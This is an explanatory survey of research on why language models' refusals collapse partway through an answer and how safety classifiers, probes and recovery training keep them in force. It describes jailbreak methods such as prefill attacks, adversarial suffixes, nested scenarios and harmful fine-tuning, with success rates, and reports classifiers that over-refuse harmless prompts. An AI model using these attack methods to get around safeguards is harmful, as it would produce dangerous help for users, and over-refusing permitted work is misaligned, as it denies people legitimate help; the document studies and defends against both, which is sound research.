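# How an explicit safety classifier keeps a language model's refusals in force throughout an answer

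## Why a refusal can give way partway through an answer

A large language model is a program that continues text. Companies that offer one as an assistant give it extra training, called safety alignment, so that it declines harmful requests. If someone asks an aligned model how to break into a house, it will usually apologise and explain why it won't help. A model writes its answer a word or so at a time, and in many models a refusal depends heavily on how the answer opens. If the first few words sound compliant, the model tends to go on and provide the harmful help.

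One remedy is to add a safety signal, a separate output that marks the text so far as safe or unsafe. The signal can come from the model itself or from a small classifier applied to the model's internal states. A system can recompute the signal during the answer and use it to start a refusal late or to maintain one. Li and Kim (2025) built such a system in *Safety Alignment Can Be Not Superficial With Explicit Safety Signals*. How much the signal can help depends on why refusals fail without it.

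### How a model writes, and what training changes

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words. From the tokens so far it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The system picks a token (the most probable one, or a weighted random draw), appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. Nothing in this loop goes back to revise. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is therefore a product of single steps,

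$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_t p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the answer tokens before position $t$. An answer's own opening is part of the input to everything after it.

Attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. For each token, the model computes three vectors (a query, a key and a value) by multiplying the token's current internal state by three learned matrices. It then scores the query against the keys of other tokens, turns the scores into weights, and adds up the values using those weights. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) writes the weights for all tokens at once as $A = \mathrm{softmax}(QK^\top/\sqrt{d_k})$, where $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key vector. Each layer runs many of these computations in parallel, called heads. Meta's seven-billion-parameter model Llama-2-7B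 has 32 layers with 32 heads each.

An attention mask determines which tokens each token can attend to. Chat models usually use a causal mask, which limits each token to itself and earlier tokens. The keys and values of old tokens therefore never change as the text grows, so the system can cache them and compute only those of the newest token. A method that updates an early token to take account of later text loses some of this saving in computation.

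Pretraining on large amounts of text yields a base model, which will often continue a harmful request with a harmful answer. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then takes prompts paired with good answers and raises the probability of each answer token in turn, by minimising $-\sum_t \log p_\theta(r_t \mid x, r_{<t})$. For a harmful prompt the good answer $r$ is a refusal. Preference training usually comes next. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) the model writes answers of its own, a reward model fitted to human comparisons scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Direct preference optimization (DPO) dispenses with the reward model and works on pairs, here a refusal $r$ and a harmful answer $h$:

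$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(r \mid x)}{p_{\text{base}}(r \mid x)} - \log\frac{p_\theta(h \mid x)}{p_{\text{base}}(h \mid x)}\right]\right).$$

The loss falls as the refusal becomes more likely relative to the harmful answer, with each probability measured against the starting model's. Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ is a scaling constant. Neither loss contains a term for how far into an answer the model must stay safe.

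### What Qi and colleagues found in 2024

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) named the problem "shallow safety alignment" in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They tested aligned models on HEx-PHI, a benchmark of 330 harmful instructions, with GPT-4 judging the answers. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and Google's Gemma-7B-1.1-IT began 96.7% with "I am unable".

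Starting the answer with a stock refusal can make a model look almost as safe as an aligned one, even if it has had no safety training. The base version of Llama-2-7B, which has had none, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions without a supplied opening, but to only 2.1% when the answer began "I apologize, but I cannot". For the base version of Gemma, the same opening reduced the figure from 85.4% to 1.0%.

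Qi and colleagues compared aligned and base models at each token position to see whether alignment training takes this shortcut. They used a jailbroken GPT-3.5-Turbo to write harmful answers to the 330 instructions, gave both kinds of model the same first tokens of each answer, and measured the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between their predictions for the next token. KL divergence is zero when two distributions are identical and grows the more they differ. It was high over the first few tokens and much lower afterwards, so once a harmful answer is under way, the aligned model's predictions are close to the base model's.

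In a prefill attack, the attacker supplies the first words of a compliant answer and lets the model continue. The attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack prompts that obtain a harmful answer, reached 42.1% on Llama-2-7B-Chat with five prefilled tokens and 57.0% with forty, so the first five account for most of the attack's success. Other attacks target the opening of the answer indirectly. Some search for a string of characters that, when added to the prompt, makes an opening like "Sure, here is" more probable. Others sample many answers at settings that make the output more random, until one doesn't begin with a refusal.

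The evidence I would lean on most, if one had to choose, comes from a different experiment in the same paper.

Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples normally raises its attack success rate (ASR) to 88.9%. When Qi and colleagues added a penalty that kept mainly the first five answer tokens close to their original probabilities, the same fine-tuning left the ASR at 4.6%. This experiment intervenes on the opening tokens, whereas the KL curves only describe them.

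*Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* (Yuan, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) similarly found that models that did not refuse at the start of an answer rarely refused later. Across 800 attack queries, Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced refusal words within the first five tokens of 478 answers, and later than that in 2. For the 70-billion-parameter version, the counts were 441 and 2.

These findings concern models from 2023 and 2024. Later papers mostly take them as given, but several show that shallow alignment depends on how a model is trained and can be trained away. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) trains models to reason about safety and reports that their divergence from the base model stays high throughout answers to safety prompts and low on general prompts. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), the model writes an assessment before deciding how to reply, and the divergence that training adds spreads over the assessment,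 peaks near the decision and then fades. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) keeps DPO but presents the data in stages. Between positions 20 and 100, its measure of how strongly training suppresses the tokens of an unsafe answer averaged 9.0 across three models, compared with 3.3 under standard DPO. A large divergence deep in an answer doesn't prove that a model is safe, since a model can move away from its base in any direction, but it is evidence against treating shallow alignment as a fixed property of language models.

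### Why training leaves the later tokens alone

The training data is part of the explanation. Qi and colleagues point out that people who write training answers do not write half a harmful reply and then refuse. In RLHF, the reward applies to answers the model itself produces. A model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so training does not penalize what it would do after one. The probability of a harmful answer $h$ to a prompt $x$ is the probability of its first token times the probability of the rest given that token, $p(h \mid x) = p(h_1 \mid x)\, p(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$. Training can drive the first factor to zero and leave the second at one. The model then looks safe because the product is zero, but it will complete the harmful answer if someone supplies $h_1$.

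Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add an explanation based on how the model learns. A model trained to predict the next token tends to continue whatever has begun. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a base model gives the first token of a refusal a 1% chance. The SFT loss there is $-\ln 0.01$, about 4.6. Twenty tokens into the refusal, the same model may already give the next token a 95% chance, for a loss of about 0.05, so training changes very little at that position.

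Their theorem makes this exact under a strong assumption. If the base model gives every next token of the training answer a probability above $1-\epsilon$ beyond some position, then the gradient of its predictions there is smaller than $C\sqrt{2\epsilon}$, where $C$ bounds how fast the logits respond to the weights. The result covers SFT and DPO, over a fixed number of sufficiently small training steps. In tests on 256 harmful instructions, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B assigned higher probabilities to the tokens after the first few in both kinds of answer, but these probabilities reached only around one half. At $\epsilon = 0.5$ the bound equals $C$, which rules out nothing. Lyu and colleagues describe the measurements as a soft analogue of the assumption. The mechanism is plausible, but the proof covers only an idealised case.

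*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) instead attributes the problem to the structure of the loss. An early token is context for every later prediction, so the weights that shape it receive gradient from many terms of the loss, while a late token affects few terms besides its own. If this is right, the imbalance would affect SFT, RLHF and DPO alike, regardless of what the training answers contain.

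A model's internal states can hold usable information about harm that its next word does not reflect, so a separate safety signal is worth trying. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the tokens that normally open an assistant's turn into half-written answers and examined the internal states at those tokens. Harmful and harmless answers became easier to tell apart from these states as the answers grew longer. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025), a study of reasoning models, traced failed refusals to a small set of attention heads in the deeper layers that lower refusal scores. Refusal can be short-lived, and it can also depend on a small part of the model. Huang and colleagues disabled 50 of the 1,024 attention heads in a Llama-3 model and obtained a harmful answer to a request it had previously refused.

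### Refusal as a yes-or-no decision

Li and Kim (2024), in *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*, proposed a simpler description of what safety training does. A model that can fulfil a harmful request must already have the knowledge to do so. They therefore argue that safety training teaches the model whether to fulfil or refuse a request, along with a few standard forms of refusal. Choosing between the two amounts to a binary classification that the model makes implicitly, without a separate output. For robust alignment, they propose that the model should be able to make this choice again at every generation step.

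*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) tried to separate the superficial part of alignment from the rest. It found that the superficial part was large, but that a remainder tied to reasoning and the use of context also mattered. But when *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026) deactivated neurons critical to reasoning, refusals survived largely intact while reasoning got markedly worse. That fits the idea that refusal is a fairly simple decision, though it leaves open whether the decision is a good one.

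In the 2025 paper, Li and Kim also say why the implicit decision fails under attack. Alignment training teaches tone, style and phrasing as well as safety, and these competing objectives dilute or override the safety signal. Their evidence is a probe experiment on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2. They took the 100 highest logits at each of the first 100 generated tokens and computed entropy, which is low when one candidate dominates and high when many are about equally likely, and sharpness, which measures how much of the probability sits on the top candidates. They compared direct harmful requests, requests with a prefilled answer, and nested requests, which hide the harmful part inside layers of an invented scenario. Entropy rose and sharpness fell from direct to prefilled to nested requests in both models, and the nested attack succeeded on both.

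Li and Kim read this as hesitation. They may be right, but the experiment shows a correlation between uncertainty and harder attacks, and dilution is only one possible cause. Some of the extra entropy may come from the kind of text alone, because a stock refusal is among the most predictable things a chat model writes, while a story on any subject is much less predictable. A harmless nested story would have been the natural control, but the three prompt types do not include one. Testing dilution itself would also require varying the training. One could align two copies of a model on the same safety data, add training on tone and style to only one of them, and compare how well their refusals hold. Without a test like that, the claim that safety competes with style remains a reasonable guess. The case for an explicit signal does not depend on that claim, because the evidence from internal states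 supports reading out a safety decision regardless of what weakened it on its way to the output.

### Training on answers that turn around

A model can also learn to turn back without any separate signal. Qi and colleagues start from triplets: a harmful instruction $x$, a harmful answer $h$ and a refusal $r$. They cut the harmful answer off after $k$ tokens and attach the refusal directly to the stump. The result reads oddly, a first step of instructions followed in mid-flow by "I cannot fulfill your request", and that oddness is the reason ordinary training data contains nothing like it. The training objective is

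$$\min_\theta\; \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(r \mid x, h_{\le k})\big] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x')\big].$$

The first term rewards the refusal given the harmful start. The harmful tokens serve only as context, so the model isn't trained to write them. Half the time $k$ is zero, which gives an ordinary refusal example, and otherwise it is a random number from 1 to 100. The second term trains the model on harmless instructions $x'$ paired with the original model's answers $y'$, to preserve the model's usefulness. Training Llama-2-7B-Chat further in this way, with 256 triplets and $\alpha = 0.2$, raised the KL divergence on later tokens and cut the success rate of forty-token prefill attacks from 57.0% to 4.5%.

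The result also suggests that the structure of the loss is not the only explanation for shallow refusals. If it were, changing the training answers should not have helped this much. A refusal that interrupts a harmful answer is improbable text, so the loss is large where the refusal begins, however late that is.

Yuan and colleagues build similar examples, in which the harmful answer can be cut at any point, and add a second loss. This loss, $-\sum_t \log P_\theta(\text{sorry} \mid q, \hat r_{<t})$, trains the model to give "sorry" as the next token at every position $t$ of the harmful answer $\hat r$ to a request $q$. A harmful answer of 200 tokens therefore trains the model to switch to a refusal at 200 positions, compared with one in the first method.

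Li and Kim object that such data covers a single reversal and would work poorly when harmful content appears several times, or first appears in the middle or near the end of an answer. The objection is only partly fair to Yuan and colleagues, since their second loss does train the model to refuse late in the answer. But the answers in their examples are harmful from the first token, so none begins with a refusal and then turns harmful.

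Lyu and colleagues tested almost exactly that case. They gave Llama-2-7B-Chat three kinds of further training and measured the attack success rate when harmful text was inserted either at the start of the answer or at a random point after a refusal had begun. In the third kind of training, they inserted harmful text at 32 random points in a refusal, picked the point where the model was most likely to continue the harmful text, and trained it to refuse from there.

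| Further training | Harm at the opening (25 / 100 tokens) | Harm after a refusal has begun (25 / 100 tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain refusals | 75.3% / 84.3% | 76.6% / 85.8% |
| Recovery from a harmful opening | 3.8% / 20.9% | 18.4% / 34.3% |
| Recovery from harm placed later | 6.5% / 21.2% | 2.7% / 5.9% |

The second row partly supports Li and Kim. Recovery training carries over to later harm, since 18.4% is far below 76.6%, but only imperfectly. The third row counts against their broader claim that more varied data leaves the root problem untouched, because training on examples of later harm closed most of the gap. The table cannot settle the case they stress most, harm that recurs, because harmful text enters each test answer only once. Protection also weakens as the harmful stretch gets longer. Both recovery methods trained on stretches of 50 tokens, and both let through about a fifth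 of attacks when the answer opened with a stretch of 100.

Recovery training has another limit that better examples would not remove. It makes the model return to refusing more often but does not measure how close the model is to doing so. An operator therefore has no score to set a threshold on and no verdicts to log. Li and Kim instead use a special [CLS] token whose output serves only the safe-or-unsafe decision. This provides such a measure, but the protection depends on how well the classifier works.

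## Choosing where the safety decision is read

A safety classifier that reads only the prompt cannot react to a harmful answer. If it reads an internal state that the model also uses to choose the next word, the two uses may interfere. Researchers have tried at least four positions from which a classifier can read. These differ in how much of the model a developer must retrain and in whether the verdict can change once the answer has begun.

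### A token reserved for the decision

The last token of the text so far is the obvious place to read the safety decision, because under a causal mask only its state can draw on the whole text. A developer can turn a language model into a classifier by adding a head, a small output layer that converts this state into a verdict. Li and Kim decided against using the last token's state because the model also needs it to predict the next word. They argue that training one state for both tasks may make the model worse at each.

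Suppose a harmful answer has just begun "Sure, here is". The model uses its state at "is" to predict a likely next word, such as "how" or "a". If a safety head also read that state to detect malicious text, both losses would adjust the same vector during training. Li and Kim instead use a [CLS] token, an idea from the 2018 language model BERT, to give the safety decision its own state.

The [CLS] token comes at the start of the input, where an ordinary causal mask would let it attend only to itself, so the design changes the mask to let it attend to later tokens. During generation, the system runs [CLS] again on either the prompt and the opening of the answer or a short stretch of the answer, depending on the verdicts so far. The verdict can therefore change from benign to malicious partway through the answer. Answer tokens can also attend to [CLS], so the safety signal can affect the text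 through attention as well as through the verdict.

This position requires training the language model along with the new head. Li and Kim fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 29,600 examples, half of them malicious requests paired with refusals. In prefill attacks on the HEx-PHI instructions, the attack success rate was 1.2% for the full system and 92.7% for a model given only ordinary fine-tuning on the same data. Adding the method to Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, which was already aligned, cut the rate from 90.9% to 2.1%.

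Those figures measure the whole system, including the refusals it inserts. The comparison models had supervised fine-tuning, DPO, RLHF or recovery training, and none of them used a safety head on the last token. The case for a separate token therefore still rests on an argument about training, which these comparisons do not test separately.

*Any-Depth Alignment* offers some indirect support. It tested several model families with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the internal states of a model whose weights stay fixed. Probes on the last generated token were less accurate, at every layer, than probes on a token that normally opens the assistant's turn. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the last-token states of harmful and harmless answers also became harder to separate as the answers grew longer. This suggests that the state of an ordinary word is a poor basis for a safety decision.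 It does not show that joint training does damage, because these models had no safety head.

### A bit set once from the prompt

Feng, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Transformer*, build the decision into the middle of the model. They start from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and leave the lower half of its layers to process the prompt as usual. A new attention block, the encoder, then lets every prompt position read every other, and a linear layer turns the result into a logit $z_0$. The safety bit is

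$$s = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } z_0 > 0 \text{ (answer)}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise (refuse).}\end{cases}$$

Another attention block passes the bit, along with a set of unsupervised bits, to the upper half of the model, which generates the answer. When Feng and colleagues varied the unsupervised bits with $s$ fixed, the wording of open-ended answers changed, but the answers to factual questions did not.

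The first training stage updates only the encoder and the linear layer, using 36,000 prompts without answers. Half are ordinary instructions from the Alpaca-GPT4 dataset, labelled safe. The other half come from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, and each had drawn at least one unsafe answer from a model. The second stage uses 9,000 Alpaca-GPT4 prompts, pairing each with a helpful answer when $s=1$ and a stock refusal when $s=0$. Because the prompt is the same in both cases, the model can only use the bit to determine which answer to give, so it learns to decline even a question about data visualization tools when the bit is 0. This stage trains the modules that carry the bit upward, along with small matrices added to the upper layers, while the lower layers and the classifier stay frozen.

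The bit works as a switch. Feng and colleagues tested it on XSTest, which has 250 harmless prompts that look dangerous and 200 harmful ones. With the bit set to 0 by hand, the model refused everything. With the bit set to 1, it answered 95.2% of the harmless prompts and refused 39.0% of the harmful ones, close to the original model's 94.8% and 42.0%. Good probe accuracy would not have shown that the bit affects refusals, since a probe can find information that the model never uses.

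The classifier that sets the bit automatically does much worse. With it, the model refused 99.5% of the harmful prompts but answered only 32.8% of the harmless ones. It refused, for example, the routine programming question "How can I kill a Python process?" Yet on held-out prompts from the training sources, the classifier separated the two classes almost perfectly, with an average logit of about 17 for safe prompts and −14 for unsafe ones.

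Feng and colleagues blame narrow training data. A more specific cause may be that all the safe prompts came from one dataset and all the unsafe ones from another. The classifier could therefore succeed by learning any difference between the datasets, including how often alarming words occur. Testing on held-out prompts from the same two datasets cannot reveal that mistake.

The same caution applies to the attack results, because the abstract's attack success rate of 0–0.7% matches only two of the three benchmarks. On the third, AdversarialQA, the rate reached 18.6–20.4% when attackers added a suffix to the prompt, depending on how the system combined the logits. The rate for those attacks was 5.8% on a version fine-tuned only on the helpful answers. The near-zero rates elsewhere may partly be due to how readily the classifier flags alarming words, which stops most attacks that contain them.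 The changes to the model also reduced its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 36.1% to 24.0%.

To counter shallow alignment, the system holds the bit fixed for every generated token, so that late tokens depend on the same decision as early ones. But the bit does not depend on the answer, so if the classifier misjudges a prompt, nothing the model writes can correct the error.

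It is also unclear how well the bit would work against a prefill attack. The four attack formats that Feng and colleagues used all alter the prompt, and every refusal in their training data begins at the first word of the answer. The model has therefore not been trained to break off a compliant opening when its bit is 0.

### The assistant header, inserted again

*Any-Depth Alignment* relies on the assistant header, the tokens that open an assistant's turn. Refusal training usually places the refusal directly after this header, so inserting the header again in the middle of an answer can make the model refuse at that point. Both variants of the method leave the language model's weights unchanged.

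In the rethinking variant, the system copies the text generated so far at intervals, for example every 100 tokens. It appends the header to the copy and lets the model write up to 20 more tokens. If those tokens contain a refusal, the system returns the refusal and ends the answer. Otherwise it discards the copy and continues the original. This needs no training or access to the model's internal states, so it can also work with some models that companies offer only as a hosted service.

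The probe variant appends the header but generates no text after it. It reads the model's internal state at one header token, usually the one that names the role ("assistant"), in a middle layer such as layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B. A logistic regression classifies that state, and the answer is stopped if the classification is harmful. In both variants, the model has the prompt and the answer so far as context, and each re-check can produce a new verdict.

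To train the probe, the researchers cut answers to 500 tokens and took a state every 25 tokens, which gave 600,000 training examples. They then tested it on harmful prefills of up to 2,500 tokens, five times the length of the training answers. Average refusal rates stayed near 100% at all depths, while the undefended models' rates fell to almost nothing. The rethinking variant's results varied more between models. Claude Sonnet 4 refused fewer than 25% of requests after a 100-token prefill, but with rethinking it refused more than 95%, even after a 500-token prefill.

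The results for Gemma-2-9B-IT with 500 harmful tokens supplied allow a comparison with other defences. "Recovery training" here means the method of Qi and colleagues, and Llama Guard 4 is a separate 12-billion-parameter guard model.

| Defence on Gemma-2-9B-IT | Refusals after 500 harmful tokens, range over four benchmarks | Harmless XSTest prompts refused or flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0–1.3% | 14.0% |
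| Recovery training | 47.0–61.3% | 12.8% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 91.0–94.9% | 1.3% |
| Header, rethinking | 79.2–93.6% | 6.2% |
| Header, probe | 99.7–100% | 0.4% |

The last column mixes two quantities. The first two rows show how often the model itself refused, while the rows for the guard model and the header methods show how often a re-check flagged a harmless prompt. The probe's rate of false alarms is very low, at 0.4%, but a user of the full system would still meet most or all of Gemma's own 14.0%, because not flagging a prompt does not undo a refusal the model has already made.

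The system re-checked every 25 tokens when tested against attacks that alter the prompt. Four such attacks succeeded more than half the time on the undefended Gemma model, and the probe reduced their success rate to 2%. An attack counted as defeated if any re-check flagged it, however late, so some harmful text may already have reached the user.

The probe also kept working after further training of the underlying model. Fifty steps of ordinary instruction tuning reduced a recovery-trained Gemma's refusal rate from 90% to 10% with 100 tokens prefilled. With the probe, the rate was still above 99% after 1,000 steps, and about 90% after fine-tuning on harmful answers. Each re-check took about 25 milliseconds regardless of the answer's length, because the system reuses the cached keys and values. A separate guard model took nearly 500 milliseconds to read an answer of 10,000 tokens.

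The prefill results should be discounted somewhat because the probe may have learned partly to recognise a writer. According to the appendix of *Any-Depth Alignment*, a jailbroken GPT model wrote the harmful answers used to train the probe, and a jailbroken GPT model also wrote the long answers for the prefill tests. The harmless training answers came from other collections. The probe cannot have learned only to recognise a writer, because it also caught nearly all the harmful answers in the prompt attacks, which the models under test wrote themselves. A cleaner experiment would train and test on harmful and harmless answers by the same writer.

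### A safety head that exists only during training

Reasoning models write out their thinking before they answer. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2025) noticed in *SafeKey* that this thinking usually begins by restating the user's request, and that the next sentence, which they call the key sentence, tends to determine whether the rest will be safe. "Hmm, this is concerning" usually leads to a refusal, while starting to plan the answer usually leads to compliance.

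The restatement can expose a harmful aim that the prompt disguised. Zhou and colleagues collected 148 restatements from successful attacks on an eight-billion-parameter model and asked the same model to judge each request from the restatement alone. It classified 80.4% correctly, although it had complied with all the attacks. GPT-4o classified 59.9% correctly. All the examples came from attacks, so a judge that called everything unsafe would have scored 100%. The results show that the restatements often contain signs of harm, but they are little evidence of how well a judge could distinguish them from restatements of harmless requests.

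SafeKey tries to make the model use that warning. During training, two linear heads predict whether the request is safe:

$$S_1 = H_1\big(\text{mean of } E(X,U)\big), \qquad S_2 = H_2\big(\text{mean of } E(U)\big).$$

Here $X$ is the prompt, $U$ is the restatement, and $E$ gives the model's last-layer states. The head $H_1$ takes everything before the key sentence as input. The head $H_2$ takes only the restatement, so a disguised prompt cannot obscure the warning in it. The prediction error propagates back through both heads and changes the model's own weights. A companion task hides the prompt and trains the model to write the key sentence from the restatement alone.

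After training, the developer discards the heads, so the running model produces no verdict to re-check or log. Any benefit has to come from changes in how the model writes.

Zhou and colleagues trained three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on 1,000 harmful and 915 harmless requests. GPT-4o then scored the models' answers for harmfulness on six safety tests. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, their method reduced the average share of answers with the highest score from 25.6% to 17.8% for the 7B model, from 23.2% to 16.3% for the 8B, and from 17.6% to 11.1% for the 14B. The heads alone lowered this share by about 6.5 points on average, compared with 1.7 for the companion task alone.

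With 20 tokens prefilled, the 8B model's rate of harmful answers fell from 24.0% to 12.4%, which is still far higher than the header probe's rate in its own tests. The three models also refused more harmless prompts, and the share they answered on XSTest was 4 to 7 percentage points lower than after ordinary fine-tuning.

To test whether the heads changed the model's states or only learned to read what was already there, Zhou and colleagues trained a version in which gradients from the heads could not reach the model. They also switched off the language loss at that stage, so the model stayed fixed and only the heads could learn. The heads' loss then stayed roughly level, whereas in the normal version it was lower throughout. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the gradients train the model to produce states with a stronger safety signal.

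That conclusion is reasonable, but the flat loss does not prove that the original states lacked a usable signal. The heads train only during the last 40% of training, which is about 30 updates given 1,915 examples, batches of 128 and five epochs. At the reported learning rate of 0.00001, a new linear classifier may learn very little in so few updates, even from informative states. *Any-Depth Alignment* read a strong signal from a frozen model of the same R1-distilled family, though at a different token and layer.

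### Does a model that recognises harm also refuse?

A read-out of harm can be accurate even when the model goes on to comply. In *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, Weng, He and colleagues (2026) measured the model's ability to recognize harm separately from its ability to refuse. In each layer, a multilayer perceptron (MLP) follows attention and processes each token's state on its own. Attention and the MLP each add an update to the state.

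To measure recognition, Weng and colleagues fitted linear probes that try to tell harmful from harmless prompts using a single update. To measure refusal, they took a state $h$, computed the logits $z(h)$ that the model would produce from it, and compared a set $R$ of refusal tokens with a set $C$ of compliance tokens:

$$\text{RES}(h) = \log\sum_{r\in R} e^{z_r(h)} - \log\sum_{c\in C} e^{z_c(h)}.$$

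An update "writes" refusal if adding it raises this score. The researchers then subtracted the average effect on harmless prompts from the average effect on harmful ones, to exclude any general tendency to refuse.

The study applied these measures to 18 pairs of base and aligned models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. In all 36 models, harm was easier to read from attention updates than from MLP updates, especially in early layers. Alignment training did not systematically improve recognition of harm, but it increased the MLPs' refusal writing in all 18 pairs. The median share of that writing in the last quarter of the layers rose from 23% in base models to 64% in aligned models. Base models therefore already carry the information that a request is harmful, and alignment training mostly adds the step from that information to a refusal.

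Jailbreaks can interfere with either the model's recognition of harm or its writing of a refusal. In the three models that Weng and colleagues profiled, an attack that wraps the request in a nested scenario left the weakest recognition signal. PAIR and AutoDAN left a stronger one but still produced little refusal writing, and they often succeeded. A probe for harm is more likely to detect attacks like these two.

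Another experiment tested whether recognizing harm causes refusal. At selected layers, it replaced the attention updates of a harmless prompt with those of a matched harmful one. With reasoning switched off, refusals of 100 harmless prompts rose from 11 to 39 in Qwen3-8B and from 14 to 58 in Gemma4-12B. When the original MLP updates in later layers were also restored, refusals fell to 14 and 16. So in these models, information about harm travels from attention to later MLPs, where it leads to refusals.

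The pattern doesn't hold in every case. In Qwen3.5-9B the replacement left the count at 29, and with reasoning switched on it barely changed behaviour in any model tested. The exact choice of layers also made only a modest difference. In Gemma4-12B, restoring randomly chosen later MLPs blocked 73.5% of the shift in the refusal score, compared with 82.3% for the selected ones.

The timing of refusal matters for where to put a re-check. In six reasoning models, harm stayed detectable throughout the thinking, but the tendency to write a refusal remained weak until the answer began, then jumped. Part of the jump may reflect format, since words such as "sorry" rarely fit in the middle of a chain of thought. Even so, the jump suggests that inserting the header helps because it recreates the position where a trained model turns recognition of harm into refusal. *Any-Depth Alignment* reports a similar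 pattern in Gemma-2, where features linked to refusal were almost inactive during a harmful answer and became active at the inserted header.

Rethinking still relies on the model to write the refusal. It underperformed on a DeepSeek model with weaker alignment, while the probe on the same header stayed near 100%. The probe only needs the model to recognize harm, because the system then stops the answer.

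A designer can also read both signals. Weng and colleagues built a router that does this before the answer starts and, if needed, adds a reminder about safety, helpfulness or both to the prompt. They tested it on jailbreaks that had previously succeeded and harmless prompts that the models had refused. Compared with reading recognition alone, reading both signals lowered the ASR from 39.9% to 35.2% and the rate of false refusals from 74.3% to 55.7%. The second signal was therefore most useful for spotting harmless requests that the model was about to refuse.

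### Which position suits which task

The results in this table come from different models and tests, so they do not rank the designs.

| Position | Text it covers | Weights that change | Can the verdict change mid-answer? | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [CLS] token (Li and Kim) | Prompt, recent answer tokens, or both, depending on the window | Language model and new head | Yes | HEx-PHI prefill ASR of 1.2% on Llama-2-7B, against 92.7% after ordinary fine-tuning |
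| Safety bit (Feng and colleagues) | Prompt only | New modules, plus small matrices in the upper layers | No | 99.5% of harmful XSTest prompts refused, but only 32.8% of harmless ones answered |
| Inserted header (*Any-Depth Alignment*) | Prompt and whole answer so far | None in the language model; the probe variant trains a small classifier | Yes | 99.7–100% refusal with the probe after 500 harmful tokens on Gemma-2-9B-IT |
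| Training-only heads (Zhou and colleagues) | Prompt and the model's restatement of it | Language model; heads discarded afterwards | No verdict at run time | Harmful answers down to 11.1–17.8%, from 17.6–25.6% after ordinary fine-tuning |

The header probe is the natural first choice for an operator who runs an existing model and wants to stop harmful answers as they appear, because it does not change the model and takes the whole answer into account. An operator who cannot read the model's internal states can fall back on rethinking, provided the model is already well aligned.

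The [CLS] token makes more sense for a developer who already plans to fine-tune the model and wants the safety signal to influence what the model writes as well as trigger a refusal. It takes more work, and nobody has yet shown that it detects harm better than a header probe on the same model.

The safety bit suits a service that needs to set the model's mode from outside, for example to keep it refusing for a whole session after a separate check has failed. The model's behavior matched the bit's setting in the XSTest trials, but the accompanying classifier is too inaccurate to choose that setting. The service would also have to restrict access to the bit, because setting it to 1 bypasses the safety decision.

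Classifier heads used only during training suit a reasoning model that other people will run on their own machines. Those users can remove a probe or a re-check, but SafeKey's effect is stored in the model's weights. Further fine-tuning might still erase that effect, so a developer would need to test for this before release.

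## Training the classifier alongside the language model

A [CLS] token's output doesn't indicate whether text is safe until it is trained to predict safety labels, and that training changes weights the model also uses to generate text. Li and Kim therefore restrict which tokens can exchange information and keep the classifier's share of the loss small. They train a base model in two stages, first with further pretraining on ordinary text and then with supervised fine-tuning on queries and answers. For a model that is already aligned, they do only the fine-tuning.

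### The two attention masks

In pretraining, [CLS] attends to every token of the text, but no other token attends to [CLS]. For the text "Bread needs flour", the mask looks like this, where a 1 means the row's token can attend to the column's token.

| | [CLS] | Bread | needs | flour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **[CLS]** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Bread** | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **needs** | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **flour** | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

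The ordinary tokens keep their causal mask, so the model still predicts each word from the words before it. The zeros in the first column stop these tokens from attending to [CLS]. Because [CLS] attends to the whole text, a token that attended to it could pick up, one layer later, which words come next. The model could then lower its loss by copying those words instead of predicting them.

Fine-tuning examples consist of a query and an answer. [CLS] now attends only to the query. Answer tokens may attend to [CLS], but query tokens may not. For the query "Bake bread" and the answer "Mix flour", the mask is:

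| | [CLS] | Bake | bread | Mix | flour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **[CLS]** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Bake** | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **bread** | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Mix** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **flour** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Joint training lets the language model learn to use the safety signal as it writes. Malicious queries in the training data are paired with refusals, so a [CLS] state that marks a query as malicious helps predict the words of a refusal. Because [CLS] cannot attend to the answer, it cannot leak later answer words to earlier ones.

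These masks, which Li and Kim describe as a way to isolate classification from generation, do so only partially during fine-tuning. Answer tokens attend to [CLS], so gradients from errors in predicting the answer also flow back into the [CLS] state.

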